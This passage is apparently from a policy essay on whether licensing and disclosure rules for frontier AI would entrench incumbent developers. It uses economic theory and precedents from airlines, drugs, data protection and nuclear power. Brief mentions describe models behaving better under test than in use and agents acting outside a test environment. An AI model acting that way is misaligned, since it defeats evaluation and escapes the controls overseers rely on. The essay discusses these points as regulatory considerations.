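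Salop and Scheffman add that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed something close to such a standard. Developers would have had to publish a framework for assessing and reducing risks, and the paper noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar ones. The law would therefore have added little to these four companies' costs. A newcomer could copy, for free, the published frameworks they had paid to develop, but it would still have to hire people able to run the tests.

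### What compliance would cost

For a leading developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, the illustrative $50 million is about 0.08% of sales. For a developer with $500 million it is 10%, and for an exempt firm it is nothing. The burden can also be compared with the cost of training, which a newcomer at the frontier must pay too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models on the pattern of aircraft certification, cites projections of $1 billion for a single model by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. At those costs, $50 million for compliance would add 5% to the cost of the 2027 model and 0.5% to that of the 2032 one. An investor willing to risk a billion dollars on a training run is unlikely to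 withdraw over an extra 5%.

Published estimates suggest that $50 million is far too high for the disclosure laws that exist. For AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, leading language models read the RAISE Act and estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At the average wage of $56.40 an hour that the California officials assumed for this kind of work, that would cost about $60,000 to $160,000.

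An estimate by language models is weak evidence, and it probably leaves out the cost of testing frontier models. But AEI criticises the law, and even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 0.3% of a company's $500 million revenue. The paperwork for California's SB 53 should cost a similar amount.

The same figures cast doubt on the complaint that differing state laws would crush small developers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California allows 15 days to report a safety incident and New York 72 hours, and only New York requires developers to register. But if all fifty states passed a law like New York's and a developer had to repeat all its compliance work for each one, the high estimate of its costs would be about $8 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 1.6% of revenue, a nuisance but hardly a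 barrier to entry.

Outside evaluation costs far more than paperwork. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture works out at $200 million a year, over a thousand times the high estimate for the RAISE Act's paperwork. Anthropic bought this evaluation voluntarily, and a legal minimum would presumably cost less. A smaller company with fewer models should also need less evaluation, so the cost isn't entirely fixed.

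| Yearly cost | Share of $65 billion revenue | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act paperwork, high estimate ($160,000) | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Illustrative figure ($50 million) | 0.08% | 10% | 5% |
| Evaluation on the scale of Anthropic's contract ($200 million) | 0.3% | 40% | 20% |

A duty to publish is therefore not a serious barrier to entry under either definition, but a duty to pay for continuing outside evaluation could be one for a developer in the right-hand columns.

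### What thresholds and exemptions change

Thresholds exempt most start-ups. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use or host other developers' models or build applications on them. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that California uses the same figure.

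Exempting developers with revenue below $500 million moves the burden to firms just above that line. Suppose crossing it costs $50 million a year, and a developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Its profit would fall as it passed $500 million and wouldn't recover until revenue reached about $625 million. That gives it a reason to stop growing, but a company that doubles its revenue every year would get through the gap in about four months, and few would turn customers away to avoid it. If the only cost of crossing were the RAISE Act's paperwork, another $400,000 of sales would cover it.

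A developer can more easily hold down its training computation, which it chooses directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep models just below compute thresholds, and they show how open the count is to dispute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and the law has to settle whether to count the repeated work. It also has to settle whether to count computation spent on generating artificial training data. If regulators respond by auditing training practices, the audits become another fixed cost, with no obvious gain in safety.

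Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young laboratory can afford. A developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's middle tier could be earning about $17 million a year, so a $50 million compliance bill would be about three times its revenue. But it would be spending some $333 million a year on AI, and the bill would add 15% to that. Spending is the better guide to whether the developer would survive, because its investors are paying for nearly everything.

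Anthropic's proposed thresholds have moved in its rivals' favour. In 2025 it suggested exempting developers with less than roughly $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in research or capital spending. By June 2026 it had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. A company trying to burden the developers just behind it would more likely have lowered the threshold, though Anthropic may have adopted the figure that California and New York already used.

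Open-weight developers give their models away, so they have little revenue over which to spread a fixed cost. The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests would exempt them from the heavier duties, but Anthropic's spending test could still cover them. Meta's advertising business would put it above the threshold on any test that counted the whole company.

Rules about derived models could affect this group more than the spending thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version of the New York bill that also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of large ones (distillation). This would have covered companies catching up cheaply, but only if they had spent $100 million on computation. The chart also explains that California counts computation used for the original training, fine-tuning and other modifications. A small firm that adapts another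 developer's published model needs to know whether the original model's computation counts towards its own total. If it does, the firm could become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars.

### Delay, refusal and liability

*Certified Safe* rates the burden on small firms and new entrants as a shallow problem, which subsidies and extra help from the regulator could solve. It rates the time and cost that approval adds to development as a deep one. That ranking seems right, because the largest burden of a licence may fall outside a firm's compliance budget.

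A 90-day wait for approval would cost a leader expecting $20 billion a year from a new model up to $4.9 billion in sales, and a newcomer expecting $500 million up to $123 million. Both would lose up to about a quarter of the year's sales, so by this measure delay doesn't favour larger firms as a fixed cost does. But the leader can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a newcomer with nothing on the market and costs of $1 billion a year would spend about $250 million during the wait. Even Stigler might accept this as a barrier to entry, since the incumbents released their first models without waiting for approval.

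McAfee and Mialon call a cost an "antitrust" barrier to entry if it delays entry and leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost. They also explain that uncertainty adds to delay, because a firm that would lose its investment if entry failed has good reason to wait until it knows more. An investor deciding in December 2026 whether to fund a new frontier laboratory doesn't know whether Congress will require approval, audits or nothing. The proposals could therefore already be discouraging entry, although no licence exists.

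The risk of refusal can deter a developer from starting a project. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the model would bring in $1.5 billion if licensed. With a 10% chance of refusal the expected profit is $350 million, and with a 35% chance there is an expected loss of $25 million. A leader the regulator knew well might face the lower risk and a little-known newcomer the higher one, in which case only the leader would go ahead. The leader could also survive a refusal, because it has other models to sell. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorise training before it begins, so some refusals would come before the developer had spent much. Others would still come after training, because the most important tests need a finished model. In practice a developer could often fix a refused model and apply again, so it wouldn't lose the whole $1 billion.

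Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less of a newcomer's cash, because a developer whose model had passed its other checks could earn money from it in the meantime.

Liability tends to favour small firms. If a model causes $10 billion of damage, a developer with $200 million in assets can pay only 2%, while a leader might have to pay it all. *Certified Safe* argues that negligence is hard to prove for systems that nobody understands well, and that liability alone may not make developers careful. Compulsory insurance would reduce the small firm's advantage, but insurers would probably charge unknown developers more.

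### Falling training costs

*Certified Safe* repeats a forecast by Paul Scharre that a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million to train by 2028. The forecast rests on two trends: the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, and the computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. Over four years, these trends would cut the cost by factors of 64 and 4 respectively, reducing $150 million to about $0.6 million, close to the forecast.

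On these figures, better algorithms would let a developer match the 2024 model in 2028 with about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, below even the European Union's lower threshold. Cheaper hardware instead brings smaller firms above a fixed threshold, because 10^26 operations would cost only about $38 million. *Certified Safe* describes a regulator that wants a higher threshold to limit its workload and a lower one to catch every dangerous model.

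Cheaper hardware also makes a fixed cost a bigger barrier over time. A $50 million compliance bill would have added a third to the cost of a $150 million training run in 2024, but would more than double the cost of a $38 million run in 2028. A licence with a compute threshold and no money test could therefore apply only to the largest developers at first and later exclude ordinary start-ups, even if nobody lobbied for that. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this because a late amendment limited it to models whose computation cost at least $100 million. The money tests in the 2026 laws and proposals mostly prevent it too, since a small firm that crosses 10^26 has only the lighter duties.

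Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace compute thresholds with a test of developer size, such as annual spending on AI research. They point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train but matched a larger model, o1, in mathematics and coding within a few months. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried that if progress came from methods like those behind o3-mini instead of larger training runs, more companies would reach the frontier and regulators would lose track of them. A spending test would also limit the burden on entrants. If the rule starts at $1 billion a year, a $50 million compliance cost can add at most 5% to a covered developer's spending.

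### When keeping a firm out is good policy

All this assumes that losing a competitor is bad, which isn't always true. McAfee and Mialon quote a third definition of a barrier, from the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker, who added to Stigler's that the cost must also distort the use of resources from society's point of view. On that definition, a licence that excludes only firms whose entry would do more harm than good isn't a barrier at all. Keeping a firm out is good policy when

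p × D > V

where p is the extra yearly chance of a catastrophe that its entry causes, D is the damage to other people that it wouldn't have to pay for, and V is the value of the competition it brings.

In the example with four firms, customers gain about $1.4 billion a year from having the fourth. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage that the firm couldn't pay for, excluding the firm is justified once it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.14 percentage points, which is too small for anyone to measure.

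V is smaller if firms' profits count as well as customers' benefit. The fourth firm takes most of its sales from the other three and spends another $1.4 billion duplicating their work, so its entry lowers the total of profits and customers' benefit by about $1 billion a year. Schmalensee credits von Weizsäcker with noticing this kind of excess entry, but argues that American antitrust policy rightly ignores it because the policy aims to benefit consumers. The result also depends on every firm selling the same thing. A newcomer with a different idea about how to build AI could be worth much more than another copy. Excess entry would be a poor reason for licensing in any case, since the incumbents would get all of the gain.

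The argument for exclusion therefore has to rest on danger, and p includes only the danger that the newcomer adds. A firm whose model can do only what published models already can adds very little. If its arrival makes the leaders cut short their own testing, the extra risk from their models counts too. A careful newcomer that takes customers from a careless incumbent could even make p negative. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can correct harms such as misinformation, so chatbots don't need licensing. This is plausible where people can compare answers, but competition wouldn't protect the victims of a pandemic that a chatbot helped cause, most of whom would never have chosen that chatbot.

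A fixed compliance cost excludes firms according to their revenue, which has no reliable connection with p. It could keep out a careful laboratory with $300 million in sales and let in a reckless one with $30 billion. The condition can justify refusing a dangerous developer, but not making the application expensive. *Certified Safe* suggests using industry fees to subsidise small and entering firms, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had also proposed public support for smaller organisations. Paying a $50 million bill for each of five newcomers a year would cost $250 million, less than a fifth of what one more competitor is worth to customers in the example, and the regulator could still refuse any of them.

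## What licensing did in other industries

Theory shows how a licence could protect incumbents, but not whether licences usually do. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plant operators all needed permission from a US regulator. All three industries can kill people, unlike most of those covered by the trucking rules and occupational licences that Stigler tested. The European Union's data protection law is a useful fourth case because it imposed compliance costs without requiring a licence.

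### Airlines

From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) applied the test of public need that Stigler described to any airline that wanted to fly between US states, and it also controlled fares. The 16 large airlines already flying in 1938, known as trunk carriers, received certificates almost automatically. The board later let in smaller airlines to serve small towns but never a new trunk carrier, and by 1978 mergers had cut the number of trunk carriers to ten. Stephen Breyer, who led a Senate investigation of the board, reported in *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982) that it received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974 and granted none.

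The board's authority stopped at state borders, so economists could compare fares it controlled with fares it didn't. Michael Levine's *Is Regulation Necessary?* (1965) found that passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco, on airlines the board didn't control, paid roughly half as much as passengers travelling a similar distance between Boston and Washington. California's good weather and heavy traffic probably explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

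It is less clear that regulation made the airlines rich. Peltzman later acknowledged that they competed away much of the gain by flying half-empty planes. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston's *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986) simulated the fares and flights of 1977 without regulation. It estimated that travellers would have been about $6 billion a year better off and that the airlines would have earned about $2.5 billion more. On that estimate, the board protected the incumbents' position without maximising their profits. However, the estimate comes from a model, and several of the old carriers went bankrupt in the decade or so after deregulation.

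Capture theory has trouble explaining the end of airline licensing, because a captured agency would be expected to defend its control over fares and entry. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, began loosening that control before Congress acted. Most of the large airlines opposed the 1978 deregulation law at first, though United, the largest, supported it. The board closed at the end of 1984.

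Airlines needed both a certificate from the board and a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress kept the safety certificate, and dozens of new airlines obtained one and started flying within a few years. The rule that had kept them out was the test of public need, which none of the 2026 AI proposals contains.

The comparison makes safety licensing look a little better than it should, because a new airline could buy planes that the FAA had already certified. A frontier developer is more like Boeing than an airline, because it would have to get its own design approved. In 1978 three American companies made large passenger jets, and since 1997 only Boeing has. Developing a jet costs so much that the market might have shrunk this far even without certification, and Airbus did enter in the 1970s with European governments' money. This history doesn't show how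 much the FAA's rules contributed to the decline.

### Drugs

Drug approval resembles the proposed AI licence more closely. From 1938, manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The agency had at most 180 days to refuse the drug, after which it could go on sale. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed the time limit and also required proof that the drug worked. American drug law thus went from letting the FDA block new drugs to requiring its approval, a step most of the 2026 AI proposals do not take.

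Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how this step affected the number of new drugs. He built a statistical model that explained the yearly number between 1948 and 1962 by the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already invented. For the years after the amendments, the model predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before), but companies introduced about 16. The number of new drugs in the United States also fell relative to Britain, from 1.13 times the British number in 1960 and 1961 to 0.52 times between 1966 and 1971.

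Peltzman checked whether the amendments had mainly kept out bad drugs, since patients lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. In their first year, new drugs launched just before 1962 took 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals but under 6% in hospitals, which suggests that hospitals' expert buyers saw through the advertising. Four years later, though, the drugs' share was almost as large in hospitals as elsewhere, so the hospitals seem to have been slow to adopt them rather than better at judging them. Peltzman concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the FDA's detailed review, and that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

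One of Peltzman's own tests gave a result more favourable to the law than his overall conclusion. He classified drugs by the American Medical Association's published evaluations, counting as doubtful any drug that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. Among the drugs he could classify, the doubtful share fell from 20% in 1960 to 1962 (16 of 80) to about 10% in 1964 to 1970 (nine of 94). Peltzman thought the risk of a chance result, about 7%, was too high, and that the money wasted on such drugs was small in any case. His model rests on only 15 yearly observations.

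More importantly for AI, Peltzman's 5% to 10% figure leaves out safety, which he treated in a separate study. Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe, created the political pressure for the amendments, although the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law. An AI licence would exist mainly to prevent disasters, so Peltzman's estimate gives some indication of its possible cost but does not measure its benefit.

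The loss fell hardest on smaller companies. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) compared American drug companies by the size of their research budgets, using trends in the United Kingdom to separate the effect of FDA rules from changes that affected the whole industry. Research productivity collapsed at the smaller American companies but fell only moderately at the largest, which seem to have come out ahead because they had fewer competitors and sold more. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a safety rule enriched the biggest firms.

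*Peltzman Revisited*, a newer reassessment, examines what happened after the government lowered barriers for makers of generic drugs (copies of existing ones) in 2017. More of them entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies also reduce the reward for inventing a drug, but the paper estimates that consumers gained more from competition than they lost. AI developers who match a leading model a few months later play a similar role to generic manufacturers, except that they don't have to wait for a patent to expire.

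### Approval that favours large firms without capture

Large drug companies also get FDA approval faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested possible reasons using 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including unapproved drugs, which most earlier studies had left out. If political influence explained the difference, firms' lobbying budgets should have predicted faster approval, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that they did.

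Two other factors explained up to 70% of the large firms' advantage. Familiarity alone explained 30% to 55%, because even a neutral regulator is more certain about firms it knows. That certainty matters to the FDA because it can't undo the damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug. When two firms merged, the combined company benefited from both firms' histories.

This can favour the worse firm. Suppose an honest, impartial regulator estimates the chance that a product is harmful, along with a margin of error, and approves the product only if the estimate plus twice the margin is below 10%. A familiar company with an estimate of 6% and a margin of 1 point scores 8% and passes. An unknown company with a lower estimate of 5% but a margin of 4 points scores 13% and fails. To pass, it must cut its margin to below 2.5 points, which takes more than two and a half times as much evidence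 because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

The remaining factor was the order in which drugs arrived. Patients press harder for the first treatment for a disease than for the fourth, so early drugs get quicker reviews. The clearest case is AIDS, where pressure on the FDA eased after it approved AZT in 1987. Later AIDS drugs generally took longer to review, although some were arguably better.

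Familiarity would probably help the leading AI developers too, because they already have a testing record. The advantage of arriving first might not carry over. A regulator would have most reason to hesitate over the first model that can design a pathogen, and, unlike a new drug, that model would have no patients waiting for it. A later model that only matched it would add less danger, so the second application might be easier.

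Licensing can favour large firms even when the regulator has not been captured. Small companies that fail to get their models licensed are disadvantaged either way, but the remedies differ. Limits on lobbying would do little about an advantage that comes from the regulator's familiarity with large firms, whereas more publicly funded testing of unknown companies would reduce it directly.

Approval can also enlarge a market. Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff develop this argument in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010). Peltzman had raised the possibility in a footnote but rejected it on his evidence. Suppose a product is worth $100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and costs $60 to supply. If buyers think half of such products work, they will pay at most $50, and nobody can sell one at a profit. If an approval process raises the share that work to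 90%, buyers will pay up to $90. The benefit is greatest for companies without a reputation of their own. A hospital that would never buy a model from an unknown laboratory might buy one that a federal agency had approved, so licensing could help some entrants compete with famous incumbents if the public trusted the tests.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union in May 2018. Any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU needs a legal ground, such as consent, and regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. Because the GDPR doesn't require a licence, it is the nearest modern test of how compliance costs and legal risk alone affect competition.

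Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

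*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, it estimated that app use and the benefit to consumers would both be about a third lower in the long run. Many of the apps that left had few users. The loss of new apps matters more, because developers can't predict at launch which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successes. Google also changed the store's technical requirements in 2018, which makes the size and cause of the fall hard to determine.

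The app figures would exaggerate the effect of AI licensing. Many app makers are hobbyists who will quit over almost any cost, and the GDPR gives small organisations few exemptions. The AI proposals, by contrast, use financial thresholds that exempt such firms entirely.

The result for websites carries over better, because it depends on the customers' behaviour. A website that used a careless supplier risked a fine itself, so it had reason to keep the suppliers it trusted and drop the rest. A bank choosing an AI model under a new licensing law would face a similar choice. It might prefer OpenAI or Google to a smaller developer because it was surer they would keep their licences, and exempting the smaller developer wouldn't change that preference. If the GDPR is a guide, how long this lasted would depend on how quickly the rules became clear.

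### Nuclear power

Since 1954, building or running a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States has required a federal licence. For decades a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to operate it, so it could spend billions on a plant before learning whether it would be allowed to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially. Local authorities had refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the utility gave up the plant in 1989.

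Strict licensing does not always enrich incumbents, since many companies that already owned nuclear reactors did badly under it. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, and after 1978 they placed no new ones for about 30 years. A public utility group in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 over its share of the Seabrook plant.

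How much of this the regulator caused is disputed. *Certified Safe* treats nuclear power as a case in which approval held back an industry, but concedes that electricity generation as a whole was stagnating. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), used five decades of cost data to find out why American reactors became so expensive. Indirect costs, such as the supervision of labour, accounted for over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the supervision was probably a response to regulation, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes.

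The nuclear licence failed to enrich its holders for three reasons relevant to AI companies. The rules kept changing and applied to half-built plants, so incumbents also paid to comply. State regulators controlled the price of electricity, which limited what a utility could earn from having fewer nuclear rivals. And nuclear plants competed mainly with coal and gas plants, which the licence did not keep out. Incumbents did receive one valuable favour, a 1957 law that capped their liability for accidents.

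Amodei has written that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, and might then need more aggressive rules. The history of nuclear reactors is the best precedent for Trump's claim that strong regulation could bankrupt the companies asking for it. But AI developers don't have regulated prices, and the closest substitutes for their models are other AI models, most of which the same licence could cover.

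### Whether drug-style approval would work for AI

Proposals for licensing AI are often modelled on the approval of drugs or aircraft designs, where testing is compulsory and the regulator can veto each product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as this combination and ask what makes it work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the companies, the tests measure known risks, and it is hard to develop or sell a drug in secret.

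**Number of applicants.** Frontier AI currently suits licensing in this respect because it has few developers, and they need so much computing power that a regulator could detect a large training run through the data centres. *Certified Safe* expects few applications at a time, which would allow quick and careful reviews. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work only if an industry is fairly concentrated. If they are right, a regulator has reason to be comfortable with a small number of developers even without encouragement from the incumbents, since each newcomer adds work and another chance of a mistake.

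A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but developers and their customers can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would therefore have to decide which changes create a new product. If no change needed approval, a developer could get a harmless version approved and add the dangerous ability later, but a regulator that had to approve every change would never clear the queue. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the companies that deploy a model may know too little about it to test it properly.

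Carpenter and Ezell think testability is perhaps the greatest obstacle. Researchers have measured drugs' effects on the liver for decades, and a trial with thousands of patients reveals any common injury. If nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 patients.

For some AI risks, testers can get much better samples than in medicine. They can put a million questions about nerve agents to a model in less time than it takes to recruit one patient. But they can't run trial pandemics. Carpenter and Ezell note that testers also look only for dangers they have thought of, and compare this with American regulators' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use, a problem that drugs don't present.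 The science has advanced since 2024, but completing an evaluation doesn't mean the risk has been measured.

**Harm before release.** Unlike an abandoned drug, a model can do damage before anyone has applied to sell it, because someone may steal its parameters or because it may act outside its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A licence that applied only to release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. This strengthens the case for the approval before training that *Certified Safe* proposes, although such approval would also give the regulator power over a newcomer's project before the newcomer had any results to show.

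AI models are also harder to withdraw after release than drugs. The FDA can recall a drug, though its follow-up has been patchy. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic admits that its plans for limiting the damage from loss of control are much less developed than those for biological and cyber attacks, and include little beyond the ability to detect and shut down a rogue system.

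**Pace of change.** *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. If an AI regulator took 11 months, open-model developers, whose models trail closed ones by about four months, would have matched the applicant well before the regulator decided. An AI review could be much shorter, because tests on a model run far faster than clinical trials, which take years and account for most of the cost of drug approval. The harder problem is writing standards that stay relevant. The American system of drug approval developed over most of a century, and its main advances, in 1938 and 1962, each followed a disaster.

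Amodei groups AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and his preferred model for regulating it is the FAA. But the United States regulates those three products differently. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them after they go on sale, whereas airliners and drugs need approval before they reach the public.

The FAA is an appealing model because flying is so safe. By *Certified Safe*'s count, only two people died on American commercial flights between 2010 and mid-2024, a period with over ten million flights a year, although a collision near Washington killed 67 in January 2025. The FAA has also turned experience into thousands of specific requirements. For example, flight attendants must have an emergency way into the cockpit in case both pilots become incapacitated. Nobody could yet write a comparable list of requirements for preventing loss of control of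 an AI system.

Detailed requirements matter for competition as well as safety, because a newcomer can design to them and prove that it has met them, so its lack of a reputation counts for less. Amodei's proposal would let the government block models that pose "unacceptable risks" in four areas. He also wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but a standard that vague leaves much to the regulator's judgment, which gives an advantage to companies the regulator already knows. An early AI licence would therefore probably favour the leaders more than a mature one would.

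### Features that went with entrenchment

The four cases suggest three features to look for in an AI licence.

| Case | Could the regulator refuse a firm as unnecessary? | Did existing products escape the new rule? | Could customers switch to something outside the rule? | What happened to incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | Yes, in effect, for the 1938 carriers | Only partly, by car, rail or flights within a state | Four decades without a new trunk carrier, but much of the profit competed away |
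| Drugs | No | Partly, since older drugs stayed on sale during a later review | Hardly | The largest gained and small firms lost most |
| Data protection | No | No | Partly, to suppliers that use no personal data | Google and Facebook gained share, but the overall effect soon faded |
| Nuclear power | No | No, even for half-built plants | Yes, to coal and gas | Orders stopped and some owners went bankrupt |

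A test of public need protected incumbents most firmly, since it kept out every would-be trunk carrier. Exempting incumbents' existing products also seems to have mattered, and this is the feature to watch in AI. If Congress required approval only for new models, a newcomer's model would have to pass a test that its rivals' existing models had never taken. Extending the rule to existing models after a transition period would remove that advantage. The airline and nuclear cases also show that incumbents gain much less from keeping rivals out if they still compete with each other or if customers can buy something else.

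Four cases are too few to establish any of this, because three yes-or-no features have eight possible combinations and some pattern will nearly always seem to fit. The industries also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as drug patents and electricity price controls. Economists wrote about airlines and drugs partly because the results were striking, and a licence that kept nobody out probably attracted few studies. Only the drug and data protection studies measured what happened to small and large firms against a usable comparison, and their findings differ on how long the large firms' advantage lasts.

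## Dependence on the companies' expertise

The FDA tends to favour companies it knows, but it employs scientists who can reanalyse a manufacturer's trial data and reach their own conclusions. The first regulator of frontier models would have few people with comparable expertise. It would depend on developers to explain what their models can do, which tests are worth running and what the results mean. A company that is the regulator's only source of information can influence its decisions without paying anyone or breaking a law.

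### What a supervisor can hide

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) argues that a company would want to buy an official's silence. In the paper's model, an agency supervises a regulated company on behalf of a legislature. The company could be an electricity supplier whose costs the public covers.

1. The company's costs are either low or high, and only the company knows which. A low-cost company can claim that its costs are high and keep the difference as rent.
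2. The legislature can't check the claim, so it employs the agency to look. Sometimes the agency finds proof of the true cost, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing.
3. Proof of low costs would end the rent, so the company would give up almost the whole rent to keep the agency quiet. Favours are awkward to pass on and sometimes illegal, so each dollar the company spends is worth less than a dollar to the agency.
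4. The legislature foresees this. It must make disclosure worth at least as much to the agency as the best favour the company could offer.

Let Δ be what the company gains from silence, k the value to the agency of each dollar the company spends on it, and R what the agency gains by disclosing instead of keeping quiet. The condition for honesty is

R ≥ k × Δ

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that wants to hide a bad test result, as the electricity supplier wanted to hide proof of its low costs. If hiding the result is worth $200 million to the developer, and each dollar of side benefit, such as a future contract, is worth 25 cents to the evaluator, the developer could offer benefits worth up to $50 million to the evaluator. To prevent this, an honest report must be worth at least that much to the evaluator. Professional pride and reputation provide part of that value, but probably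 not all of it.

The legislature could pay the difference. If one model in ten produced a result that bad, a $50 million bonus would cost an average of $5 million per model tested. The legislature could also reduce the developer's potential loss. If a bad result meant a month's delay for repairs instead of a refusal, the developer might lose only $40 million, and a $10 million bonus would be enough to keep the evaluator honest. In Laffont and Tirole's model the legislature does some of both. The bonuses use public money, and a developer that risks only a short delay has less reason to avoid bad results, just as the electricity supplier in their model has less reason to cut its costs. The threat of capture therefore harms the public even if no company ever offers a favour.

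AI testing differs importantly from the economic model because an evaluator can exaggerate. A transcript of an AI system giving a working recipe for a nerve agent is close to proof, but a judgment that a system is likely to escape human control is not. An evaluator who earned $50 million for every alarming judgment would have a reason to make more of them, so large rewards suit only findings that somebody else can check.

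The theory also predicts that a developer that gains from secrecy will have more influence over an evaluator than users who gain from publication, even if the users are organised. Interest groups have reason to reward an agency for hiding evidence, but not for disclosing it, because the legislature already wants disclosure. A leading developer could in principle persuade an evaluator it shares with an entrant to hide evidence that the entrant's model is safe, but the entrant would also have that evidence and would publish it. The theory therefore suggests that evaluators are more likely to be lenient with their clients than to keep out their clients' rivals.

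### Complexity, overload and shared outlook

Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014) models how capture can occur even when regulators get no side benefit. In the model, some subjects are so complicated that an agency can learn about them only from the industry. The agency follows the industry's advice even when it knows the advice is slanted, because a slanted rule may still be better than an uninformed one. For AI, the model predicts that early rules will stay close to what the leading developers already do. The safety frameworks that California and New York require fit this prediction, since several leading companies already had such frameworks.

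Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes the opposite problem, an agency with too much information. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits the length of those comments. A company can submit thousands of technical pages that the agency must answer for its rule to survive in court, while groups with less money give up trying to follow. Wagner later studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution with Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) reports that industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.

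In AI regulation, the writing of standards deserves the most attention. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google would have the staff to comment on every draft, but a new laboratory with 50 employees probably wouldn't. The newcomer might then face a standard based on its rivals' methods, even if nobody meant to exclude it.

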